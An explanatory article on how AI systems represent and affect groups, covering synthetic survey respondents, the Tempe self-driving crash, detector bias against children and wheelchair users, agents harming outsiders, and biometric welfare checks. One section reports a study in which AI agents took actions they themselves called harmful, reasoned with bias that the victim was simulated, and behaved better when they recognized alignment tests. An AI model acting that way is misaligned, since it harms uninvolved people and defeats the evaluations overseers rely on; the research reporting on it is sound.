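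A chatbot can avoid part of this choice by not giving everyone the same opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims: distributional pluralism reproduces the population's split, as in the last row of the table; Overton pluralism presents a range of defensible views in one answer; and steerable pluralism answers from a perspective that someone specifies. Steering could give all users their first choice if the chatbot knew their preferences, but it would have to ask or guess, might misread them, and might only ever tell people what they already think. Presenting a range of views requires no guess about the user, but somebody must decide which views to include, and the answer is longer.

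### Whether a model should mirror opinion at all

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that many common opinions are false or harmful, so matching the population is the wrong goal for a model, even though survey scores and proportional methods can make it seem right. People in rich countries, for example, typically underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. Where bribery is normal, a chatbot that adopted local values would help people arrange bribes.

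One proposal is to train AI to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, regardless of what raters prefer. A chatbot could write a persuasive sales pitch but could not invent a customer's testimonial. Within these limits, it could adapt to different languages, customs and legitimate values.

The argument is strongest for questions of fact. The European survey asks whether climate change has natural or human causes, and the score counts the answer like any other opinion. A model that moved closer to people who deny human influence would represent them better but also mislead them. Accuracy and representation can conflict in practice too. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every survey respondent would agree that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead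 predicted more skepticism than people expressed, so training for accuracy is not the only source of error.

Facts do not settle how much a government should redistribute income. Kazeev and Phan accept this and leave such tradeoffs open, so a developer who adopts their floor still needs one of the rules above for the questions it does not cover.

Critics can also ask who sets the floor. Kazeev and Phan reply that it matches what people want on reflection, which is an accurate AI rather than a flattering one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study supports them in that many respondents wanted truthfulness, but respondents disagreed about whether truth means expert consensus or hearing every side. Kazeev and Phan would test accuracy against outcomes, such as whether forecasts come true, instead of asking raters. This test works for vaccination rates but not for deciding how much space a minority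 theory deserves. Lawfulness is also an uncertain guide, since some governments require models to endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan say that when such a claim is false, a developer must obey or leave the market.

The floor does not clearly cover opinions that are unjust rather than false. The European survey includes a question on whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same adoption rights as straight couples. If a model moved toward opponents' answers, its score for some religious groups would rise, but gay users would be told that they deserve fewer rights. Matching one group's opinions more closely can therefore be a representational harm to another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the general point that reproducing a population's views may amplify its biases.

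A chatbot that refuses to match those opponents can still treat them respectfully, explain their reasons accurately and help them write a letter to a legislator. Even advocates of pairwise calibration think a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested subjects, although they warn that neutral wording can hide a bias and that frequent refusals make a chatbot less useful.

A chatbot can also report how opinion is divided without adopting any view. The percentages that models wrote in Liu and colleagues' study were closer to public opinion than the models' own answers, but the Mongolian result shows that these percentages may be guesses. A chatbot that can look up the survey could give the user the real figures.

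## Models that answer on behalf of a group

When nobody has surveyed a group, companies and researchers increasingly ask a language model to answer in place of its members.

Researchers use the term silicon sampling for having a model answer in place of people. The guide *Synthetic respondents* distinguishes two versions. In group simulation, researchers give a model demographic profiles, such as Republicans aged 30 to 45, and try to reproduce the spread of that group's answers. A digital twin imitates one real person, using their past survey answers or demographic details.

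Surveying real people is slow and expensive. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says a four-week survey costs $20,000.

Several large polling companies are now testing or selling AI agents that simulate survey respondents. Starting in fall 2025, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its American panel in depth and used the interviews to build agents with the company Simile. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, promise that Gallup will not use the agents for its published population estimates. Simile quotes satisfied executives at CVS Health, the drinks company Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú. YouGov offers AI twins of its own panel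 members, and Ipsos is developing twins with Stanford University. Political campaigns may follow. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes the promise of focus groups of hundreds or thousands of artificial voters.

### Three ways to bring a group into a prompt

A prompt can mention a group in three ways, which researchers often treat as interchangeable:

- *Personalization* tells the model about its user: "I am from Jordan."
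- A *persona* tells the model whom to imitate: "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
- *Forecasting* asks for a prediction: "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

All three should give the same answer to a factual question, such as whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive, but they can differ on how important God is in life. A Jordanian who mentions her country may want help thinking about that question, and a guess based on what most Jordanians believe could be wrong about her.

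Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the three using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Mexico. They measured how much closer each prompt brought a model to the human answers:

$$\text{alignment}=d(B,H)-d(R,H)$$

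Here $B$ is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, $R$ is its answer to the new prompt, $H$ is the distribution of human answers, and $d$ is a distance from 0 to 1. A negative score means the new prompt moved the model's answer further from the human answers.

| Model | Personalization | Persona | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
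| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Forecasting reduced the distance between GPT-5.4's answers and the human answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Stating the user's country changed the model's answers by an average of 0.166 but left them almost as far from the human answers. A user who mentions where she is from may therefore get a different answer that is no closer to what people from her country think.

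The forecasts improved most where a country differs from English-speaking ones in well-known ways. Jordan showed the largest gain for three of the four models, and questions about religion and science improved more than most others. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. It also predicted far more trust in institutions than Indians expressed, and underestimated the high trust in China. The models seem to know broad contrasts between countries, and these can improve an average, but stereotypes consist of the same contrasts.

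The score cannot detect a stereotype because it compares a single answer with a whole population. If 70 percent of Jordanians choose A and 30 percent choose B, a model that answers A is 0.3 away from the population, which is the closest any single answer can get. A model can therefore get the best possible score by always giving the typical answer, even though this leaves the 30 percent unrepresented.

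### Outsiders' descriptions and missing variety

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that simulated respondents fail in two ways. The first is misportrayal, in which a model describes a group as outsiders imagine it. Online text rarely records who wrote it, and when a text mentions "a blind person", the author is often sighted. The second is flattening, in which a model gives much the same answer on behalf of every member of a group.

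The study tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, it collected 100 answers from members, 100 from outsiders imitating members, and 100 from each of four models. All answers were free text. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, and others covered politics and whether a message was offensive.

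On the question about life in America, Wang's team compared the four models using six measures of similarity, for 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. White people rarely mention their own race, so other people may write much of the text that mentions it. On political questions, misportrayal was less common for white people but remained frequent for the other two groups. All six measures score the same answers, so a result of 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be.

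When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Blind people have opinions about immigration that have nothing to do with their eyesight. Wang and colleagues compare such answers to studies that blindfold sighted people instead of recruiting blind people.

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated.

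Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training loss, which rewards likely text. This explanation is weaker than the finding itself. If 70 percent of a group's texts express view A and 30 percent express view B, a model that gives A a probability of $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $q=0.7$, and more than doubles, to 1.39, when $q=0.99$. Training on text should therefore preserve disagreement in the text. Later training on human feedback is a more likely cause of the lost variety, because it can turn a small majority into a large one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the least varied answers, typically covering only three of five answer categories in 100 responses, and the researchers also suspect feedback training.

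Prompting a model with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, probably because names appear beside people's own writing more often than labels do. Making GPT-4's output more random produced nonsense before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

Those models date from 2023, but newer systems have similar faults. The Pew Research Center tested digital twins against its own polls and found them especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. These two errors can occur together. If 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another support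 a policy, a model that gives everyone their group's most common answer turns a 15-point difference into a 100-point one.

The polling company Verasight reported similar problems in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris). Simulated answers were off by 4 to 23 percentage points overall, depending on the model, and by an average of 8 points for demographic subgroups. Errors grew on questions that went beyond the models' training data. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites an error of up to 15 points in estimating Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump.

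Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains when simulations fail. Election results provide a more independent check. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points in 14 Senate races in 2026. Polling averages were not very accurate either, typically missing it by 6.4 points.

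### Right percentages, wrong combinations

A simulation of a group can get every percentage right and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose a city surveys 100 members of an immigrant community, and also simulates 100, to learn how to offer the community a benefits form.

| Answers | Real members | Simulated members |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a translation, has no internet | 45 | 25 |
| Needs a translation, has internet | 5 | 25 |
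| Reads English, has no internet | 5 | 25 |
| Reads English, has internet | 45 | 25 |

Among both the real and the simulated members, 50 percent need a translation and 50 percent have no internet. The correlation between the two needs is 0.8 among the real members and zero among the simulated ones. If the city relies on the simulation and puts a translated form online, it will expect to reach 25 of the 50 people who need a translation, but it will reach only five.

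Researchers can easily produce the simulated column by accident. If they ask a model each question separately and tell it only which group to answer for, nothing connects one answer to the next.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such connections. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They compared a small model, Phi-3 Mini, given persona prompts, with versions of it that other researchers had trained further on Reddit posts by members of each group. They collected 500 answers to each question.

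The further-trained versions came closer than the persona prompts to the human percentages for eight of the ten groups. The team then averaged each group's answers and checked which averages rose and fell together across groups, such as whether groups that value family more also respect authority more. This pattern correlated at 0.999 between two random halves of the human sample. The persona prompts' correlation with the human pattern was 0.158, and the further-trained versions did worse, at 0.090.

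This test is coarser than the table because it compares groups' averages rather than individuals' answers. A larger model might also do better. But the result shows that a developer cannot infer one kind of accuracy from the other.

Some researchers hope to improve simulations by training a separate model for each population. Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did this in *PALMs* for the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. They started with records of which of two chatbot answers real people preferred. Another model wrote explanations of each choice based on the person's demographics and on theories of personality, culture and morality. Each country's model learned to predict people's choices with these explanations as context.

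On average, the country models matched their populations 8.59 percent better than the best alternative, with gains ranging from about 2 percent in France to 14 percent in India. CultureLLM, an earlier model trained on survey data, did worse in all five countries than a general model with no such training. The explanations may help because they give the model reasons that apply to new questions. But they are plausible stories written by a model given only the person's demographics and choice, so they could introduce stereotypes. Dey's team translated all the training examples into English and acknowledges that using one model per country flattens regional and social differences. The survey tests compared answers one question at a time, so they do not show whether the models combine opinions as real people do.

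### When simulation helps

The case for simulation is strongest when researchers use it to compare options. Bickley describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. An experiment measures the difference between two conditions, so if a model overstates support for a policy by 10 points in both, the errors cancel out.

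*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that simulated shoppers reached about 90 percent of the reliability of human surveys in a study by Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs. The study used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. It measured what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy.

Simulated respondents are also useful for testing a draft questionnaire, because a researcher can find and fix confusing questions before paying real respondents. A wrong answer from the simulation does little harm, since the researcher can reread the question to see whether the problem is real, and people will still answer the final version. Marlar and Ritter see potential in this use. Wang and colleagues accept it too, and think simulation may also be justified when the material would distress human participants.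 They found little misportrayal when models judged whether messages were offensive. For brainstorming, they found that prompts about hobbies, pets or other details produced at least as wide a range of answers as prompts about race or gender, with less risk of stereotyping.

For a small charity that cannot afford a survey, simulated clients are better than none if the charity uses them to look for problems it can then confirm. If a simulated client says that an office is hard to reach by bus, someone can check the timetable. But if every simulated client approves of a plan, the charity has no similar way to check, and flattening makes such agreement more likely. The charity is then worse off than if it had admitted that it did not know. A cheap simulation may also persuade an organization to cancel a survey it could have afforded.

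In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish invalid results from epistemic injustice, which occurs when a model systematically misrepresents certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge. Even a perfectly accurate simulation would be open to the objection that it doesn't ask the people it represents. The Pew Research Center thinks AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that asking real people is part of the point of polling. A survey participant can object to the question or raise a problem that the researchers had not considered. The objection to simulation matters more when a group's answers help decide how others will treat it than when they help a company choose an advertising slogan.

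### Why small groups are hardest to check

Organizations have to compare a simulation with real answers to know whether they can trust it. For a random sample of $n$ people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, the poll will include about ten of its members, with a margin of error of 31 points. A simulation could be wrong about this group by 15 or even 30 points without the poll clearly showing it. FlowingData reports an error of about 30 points for one very small group, but much of that difference might come from having polled so few of its members.

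Simulating a million people would shrink the calculated margin of error to 0.1 percentage points without correcting the model's mistakes about the group. YouGov acknowledges that simulated answers cannot have a true margin of error, and it asks real panel members to verify them.

Marlar and Ritter list studying hard-to-reach populations among the possible uses of Gallup's agents. Simulation would save the most money on polling these groups, but there are also the fewest real answers from them for building and testing it. Reducing the margin of error to 15 points for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would take about 43 of its members, or a random poll of 4,300 people. An organization that recruits those 43 people directly can ask them its own questions while it tests the simulation. It can then use the simulation for other questions only to the extent that the accuracy found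 in the test carries over to them.

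## People affected by a system who are not its users

Many people encounter AI only through systems that others use. An affected non-user may be a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, someone selling to a buyer's AI agent, or a claimant refused benefits by a welfare office's software. A city may also design a benefits form around a model's simulation of how a group would answer, even though the group's members never use the model.

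Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning, who developed value-sensitive design, used medical records software as an example of a system with indirect stakeholders. Designers of this software had often considered the doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers who would use it, but paid too little attention to the privacy of the patients whose information it held.

Non-users, such as pedestrians, also have less power to correct a system because they have no business to take elsewhere. A dissatisfied user can complain or switch to a competitor, and the developer loses money.

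A system can fail these people in two ways. It may have no adequate model of a person, so it cannot recognize who is there or predict what they will do. Or it may have an adequate model but give the person no weight when it chooses an action. Better information can fix the first problem but not the second.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an SUV that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records and found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

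The software predicted where an object would go in three steps:

1. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
2. It assigned the object a typical goal for that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.
3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict a path.

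The software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. Herzberg's classification changed repeatedly, so the software kept disregarding the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
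| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The lost time mattered because the braking a car needs rises as the distance shrinks. To stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$, it must slow down at a rate of

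$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}$$

When the sensors first detected Herzberg, the car was traveling at about 20 meters per second and was roughly 110 meters from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 1.8 meters per second squared, about a quarter of the software's limit of 7. By 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 meters left, stopping would have required about 8.5, which was over the limit.

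Classifying Herzberg correctly might not have been enough. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes a document in which investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's more precise full report, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it tracked their movement and kept classifying them as pedestrians.

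Pedestrians could be expected on that stretch of road. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, along with signs telling pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day that June, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

Uber's design also affected the risk to people outside the car. Once the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

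Needless hard braking is dangerous too. Uber expected the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable.

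### Detecting children and wheelchair users

Any car that relies on cameras needs a detector, a program that finds people in images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight research detectors on street photographs from Europe and the United States. On average, the miss rate was 20.14 percent higher for children than for adults. The gaps by gender and skin tone were only 1.19 and 0.44 percent, although the detectors missed more women than men at night. The researchers included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so children hidden behind parked cars do not explain the age gap.

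An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), found that all 24 of the top-performing detectors it examined missed children more often than adults. It suggested that detectors have few examples of children, who make up a small share of the population and are often in school when researchers take street photographs. It also suggested that children are harder to detect because they are smaller and run, play and bend down more than adults do. More photographs of children would help with the shortage of examples and the unusual poses, but detecting a child who covers too few pixels may also require a higher-resolution camera.

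Both studies tested published research programs, not the complete systems in cars on the road. Those systems may also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Extra sensors do not guarantee a correct response, since the Uber car hit Herzberg even though its radar and lidar had detected her.

After detecting a child, a car also has to predict what the child will do. According to *VLM-VPI* (2026), existing systems do not account for well-documented differences in how people of different ages cross the road. A car could therefore recognize a child at the curb and still predict that the child will wait as an adult would.

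Even basic measurements are scarce for wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) point out in *PMMA* that widely used driving datasets such as Waymo's and Cityscapes label pedestrians without recording whether they use a wheelchair, walker or cane. Another dataset, nuScenes, has a separate label for people in wheelchairs. A developer who tests a detector on a dataset without such labels gets one score for all pedestrians, which could be excellent even if the detector missed most wheelchair users.

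Liu and colleagues made a dataset of more than 28,000 images to help fill this gap. It has nine categories, including people in wheelchairs, people pushing them and people resting on walkers. They trained seven detectors on it, and the best scored 49.5 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. The measure penalizes a detector for confusing the categories or drawing a box in slightly the wrong place, as well as for missing people, so this score does not mean that the detector missed half of them. The people in the images were graduate students acting as users of mobility aids, and the camera stood on a four-meter pole in a parking lot. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a car would detect an actual wheelchair user on a busy street.

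In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found that hiding a pedestrian's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A wheelchair covers part of the legs and changes their outline, so it might also make detection less likely. Developers could check this with fairly little effort by labeling the wheelchair users already in their street images and reporting a separate miss rate for them.

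### When a model has the facts and acts anyway

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, may have enough information to recognize that an action would harm someone and still take it. In an October 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 increasing amounts of information indicating that the target of a harmful action was a real person with no connection to its task. This information made the model more likely to call the action harmful when asked about it separately, but no less likely to take it.

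Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently took actions that they described as harmful when asked. In the runs where models acted harmfully, they had explicitly considered harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model.

An explicit prohibition worked much better than information alone. With only the information, Mythos 5 took the harmful action in every run. When the researchers added an instruction not to act, it still took the action in 3 of 25 runs. That is far too often for an agent that can affect strangers, but the difference suggests that the model responded more to a rule than to facts about the person.

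Mythos 5 frequently claimed that the person was simulated, and the pattern of its errors suggests bias. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the person was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the person was not. Unbiased errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training models to complete tasks encourages it, though they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this. If they are right, the two failures are connected, because a goal that gives a person no weight can also distort the model's beliefs about that person. Better information may then fail to correct even those beliefs.

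Anthropic reached a similar conclusion after investigating separate incidents involving its models. It described the models' biased reasoning about whether they were on the real internet, and their recklessness, which it defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

The models also held back for different reasons. In a broader set of simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that five of the eight models, when they stopped, mostly reasoned that the action was harmful or outside their task. Mythos 5 and two others mostly cited practical obstacles, which protect people only until a more capable model gets around them.

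These experiments were all simulated cybersecurity tasks, so they do not show how often agents disregard outsiders when booking travel or managing a warehouse. The results also depended on how the question was worded, and only three models showed a clear gap between answer and action when the researchers asked simply whether the person was real. Newer Anthropic models behaved better, but they also recognized more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

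### Exchange rates between lives

A model may also give some outsiders more weight than others. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, argues that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems". Its best-known result was that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently by nationality, trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

No one asked GPT-4o for that ratio. The researchers had the model choose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that best reproduced the choices:

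$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a difference in utility into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the probability is 50 percent.

Next, they fitted a curve for each country $c$, describing how utility rises with the number of lives saved, $N$:

$$U_c(N)=a_c\ln N+b_c$$

The exchange rate between two countries is the pair of numbers at which their utilities are equal. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

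$$N=e^{(b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

The slope strongly affects this number. If the gap between the two countries is 0.36, one Japanese life equals about 1.4 American lives with a slope of 1, and ten with a slope of 0.156. A low slope means that the model hardly responds to the number of lives, so a slight preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate.

A ratio of ten to one means that the model favors one Japanese life over one American life about as strongly as it favors ten lives over one in the same country. If both variances are 1, a gap of 0.36 means the model chooses the favored outcome only 60 percent of the time. A model that picks ten lives over one only 60 percent of the time is probably not weighing lives carefully.

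Critics also object that the method forces the model to choose. A model that weighs two lives equally must still name one, and any small habit that breaks the tie then looks like a preference. Such a habit alone would not produce a ten-to-one ratio, because a model sensitive to the number of lives would still save two Americans over one Japanese person. But it could produce that ratio if the model were only weakly sensitive to the number of lives.

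In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined the effect of forced choices. When they repeated the comparison with a neutral option, the model mostly chose that option. Repeating the original procedure on newer models would not answer the objection, since those models would also have to pick a side.

The neutral answers do not prove that the model would treat people equally, either. Developers train chatbots to avoid ranking people by nationality, and the UK study shows that a model's answer to a direct question can differ from its behavior during a task. A better test would give an agent a job, such as allocating scarce medicine, and vary only the recipients' nationalities. Separate trials should vary the number of recipients, to check that the agent responds to how many people are affected.

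### What developers' rules say about third parties

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in its January 2026 version, calls the parties whose instructions Claude follows its "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. The constitution lists "not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf" among the standards of a conscientious professional. It also says that in a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but should not represent that side's interests.

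The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec list preventing "serious harm to users or others" as one of their goals. They rely more on limiting what a model may do, and they tell models not to adopt extra goals such as enforcing laws or morality. An OpenAI model should therefore refuse to help a user defraud a stranger, but it should not investigate the user on the stranger's behalf.

Both documents protect outsiders from serious harm without making the model their advocate. Anthropic's requires more judgment about outsiders' interests, which could help in situations that no rule anticipates but also leaves more room for the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in its own models.

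### How much weight outsiders should get

One argument for weighing outsiders' interests is that every user is an outsider to everyone else's agent. If all agents ignored harm to others, each user would gain a little from their own agent but be harmed by millions of others. But an individual would still be better off if only their own agent ignored such harm, so competition for customers will not necessarily produce agents that take outsiders into account. Developers or legislators would have to set a common standard.

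The main objection to an agent that considers outsiders' interests is that it serves its user less well. A buyer who wants the lowest price doesn't want an agent that gives weight to the seller's income. The agent also usually has only the user's side of a dispute and may misjudge what an outsider needs. If a tenant asks for a firm letter about a broken boiler, an agent that softens it for the landlord's sake helps the landlord when it should help the tenant. Users may also stop confiding in an agent that might act against them.

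How serious this objection is depends on how much weight the outsiders get. Suppose an agent takes an action only if

$$u-w\,c>0$$

where $u$ is the user's gain, $c$ is the cost to outsiders and $w$ is the weight on that cost. The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

| Action | User's gain | Outsiders' cost | $w=0$ | $w=0.1$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold ten restaurant tables until the user picks one | $5 | $200 | Acts | Refuses | Refuses |
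| Bargain $500 off the price of a used car | $500 | $500 | Acts | Acts | Refuses |
| Hide a $3,000 fault when selling the car | $3,000 | $3,000 | Acts | Acts | Refuses |

Giving outsiders a weight of 0.1 is enough to stop the agent from holding tables it doesn't need, and still lets it bargain. The objection is therefore much stronger against an agent that counts everyone equally than against one that gives outsiders a modest weight. Users would lose little under a modest weight, because it would rule out only actions that harm others far more than they help the user.

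However, no weight can separate the last two cases. Bargaining and hiding the fault both move money from one person to another, so the formula treats them alike. Hiding the fault is deceptive, and only a rule against deception will stop it while allowing bargaining. Human professions work in a similar way. A lawyer argues one side and does not have to balance it against the other side's interests, but she may not lie to the court.

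People still disagree about how far to trust an agent's judgment beyond such rules. The UK study supports explicit prohibitions for serious harms, since a prohibition changed Mythos 5's behavior much more than information about the person did. Agents still need judgment for the many small harms that no rule covers, such as the restaurant's empty tables.

Rules and weights cannot protect a person the system fails to recognize. A rule to brake for every pedestrian would not have saved Herzberg, because the software never classified her as one.

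## What exclusion costs people: benefits, identity checks and repeated rejection

A welfare office's software can also fail to recognize someone because a record is out of date or a camera fails to match their face to the photograph on file. Usually, the office then refuses them a payment or a bag of food, and they borrow money or go hungry while they appeal. The appeal may rely on the same faulty record.

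The number of people who finally lose out therefore depends on more than the system's error rate:

$$L=N\,e\,(1-a\,s)$$

Here $N$ is the number of entitled people who apply, $e$ is the share the system wrongly refuses, $a$ is the share of those who appeal and $s$ is the share of their appeals that succeed. If a system wrongly refuses 2 percent of a million entitled applicants, half of them appeal and 80 percent of the appeals succeed, 12,000 people are left without the benefit. If only 1 percent of the appeals succeed, the number rises to 19,900.

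### Why stricter checks exclude more people

An exclusion error occurs when a scheme refuses someone who is entitled to a benefit, and an inclusion error when it pays someone who isn't. Officials tighten checks to reduce inclusion errors, but an entitled person can fail each new check too. The table shows an invented scheme with 1,000 applicants, 900 of whom are entitled.

| Check | Entitled people refused | Ineligible people paid |
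|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 | 50 |
| Strict | 45 | 20 |

The strict check stops 30 more ineligible people but turns away 36 more entitled ones. It wrongly refuses only 5 percent of entitled applicants, but that is many people when nearly all applicants are entitled.

Better information can reduce both errors at once. A check stops only the fraud it can detect. A fingerprint scan can prevent a shopkeeper from claiming rations for a customer who never came, but not from recording five kilograms of rice and handing over four.

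### Fingerprint checks for food rations in India

India sells subsidized grain to poor households through local ration shops. Many states now require customers to prove their identity with Aadhaar, a national ID number linked to fingerprints and other biometric data. The best causal evidence on the effects comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), which studied a part of the state of Jharkhand with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state introduced the fingerprint requirement earlier in randomly chosen areas, so the researchers could attribute later differences between areas to the requirement.

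By itself, the requirement did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government supplied but households never received. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. For the roughly 23 percent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, the value of the food they received fell by about 10 percent.

The state then began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send. It sent less to shops whose records implied they still had grain in stock. Corruption fell, but some shops no longer had the grain their records implied, and customers bore part of the shortage. The researchers estimate that roughly a fifth to a third of what the government saved was food that households would otherwise have received.

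Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. If all of them lived in the study area, that would be 10 to 13 percent of its beneficiaries.

In a rejoinder on the website Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues argued that the researchers' summaries of these findings wrongly implied there was experimental evidence that leakage fell after the fingerprint checks began. The state introduced the second reform everywhere at once, so the evidence for the savings, and for many of the losses, comes from comparing periods before and after the reform, which is weaker than a randomized comparison. The evidence is stronger for the loss to households without a linked number.

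Most of this system compares a fingerprint with a stored one and applies fixed rules, so it is not AI in the sense of a model that learns whom to serve. A more accurate scanner would not help a household with no linked number, because the household is absent from the system's records.

### Face checks for mothers and young children

India later added face recognition to a nutrition program that gives take-home food to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Since July 2025, workers at village centers have had to match a recipient's face before handing over the food. BOOM, an Indian news site, described a worker coaching a woman to blink and to cover her head with her scarf, as she had in the stored photograph.

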